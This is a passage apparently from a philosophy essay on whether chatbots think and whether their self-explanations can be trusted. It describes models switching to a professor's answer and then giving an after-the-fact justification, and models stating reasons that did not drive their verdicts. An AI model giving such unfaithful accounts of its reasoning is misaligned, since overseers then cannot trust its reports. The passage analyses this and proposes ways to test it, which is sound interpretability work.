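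False accounts matter more for richer senses of thought such as Boghossian's, in which a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. We usually learn what a person took to support her conclusion by listening to her argue. But if a model switches to the professor's answer and then defends it with an argument from chemistry, we can't tell from that argument what the model took to support the answer, or whether it took anything to support it.

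We also can't settle whether a chatbot thinks by asking it. Its developers may have trained it to say that it is only a program with no thoughts, so its denials are no more reliable than its claims to be puzzled.

If models explained themselves reliably, their opacity would matter much less. An engineer who couldn't tell from the weights why a model had called a mushroom poisonous could ask it. The model may well reply that white gills are typical of a deadly species. But it might give that reason even if it calls every wild mushroom poisonous, because the same reason appears in field guides. The reply can still help the engineer decide what to test. She can change only the gill color in the description to brown and see whether the model's verdict changes. If the model has written a chain of thought, she can alter the line about the gills and let it continue from there.
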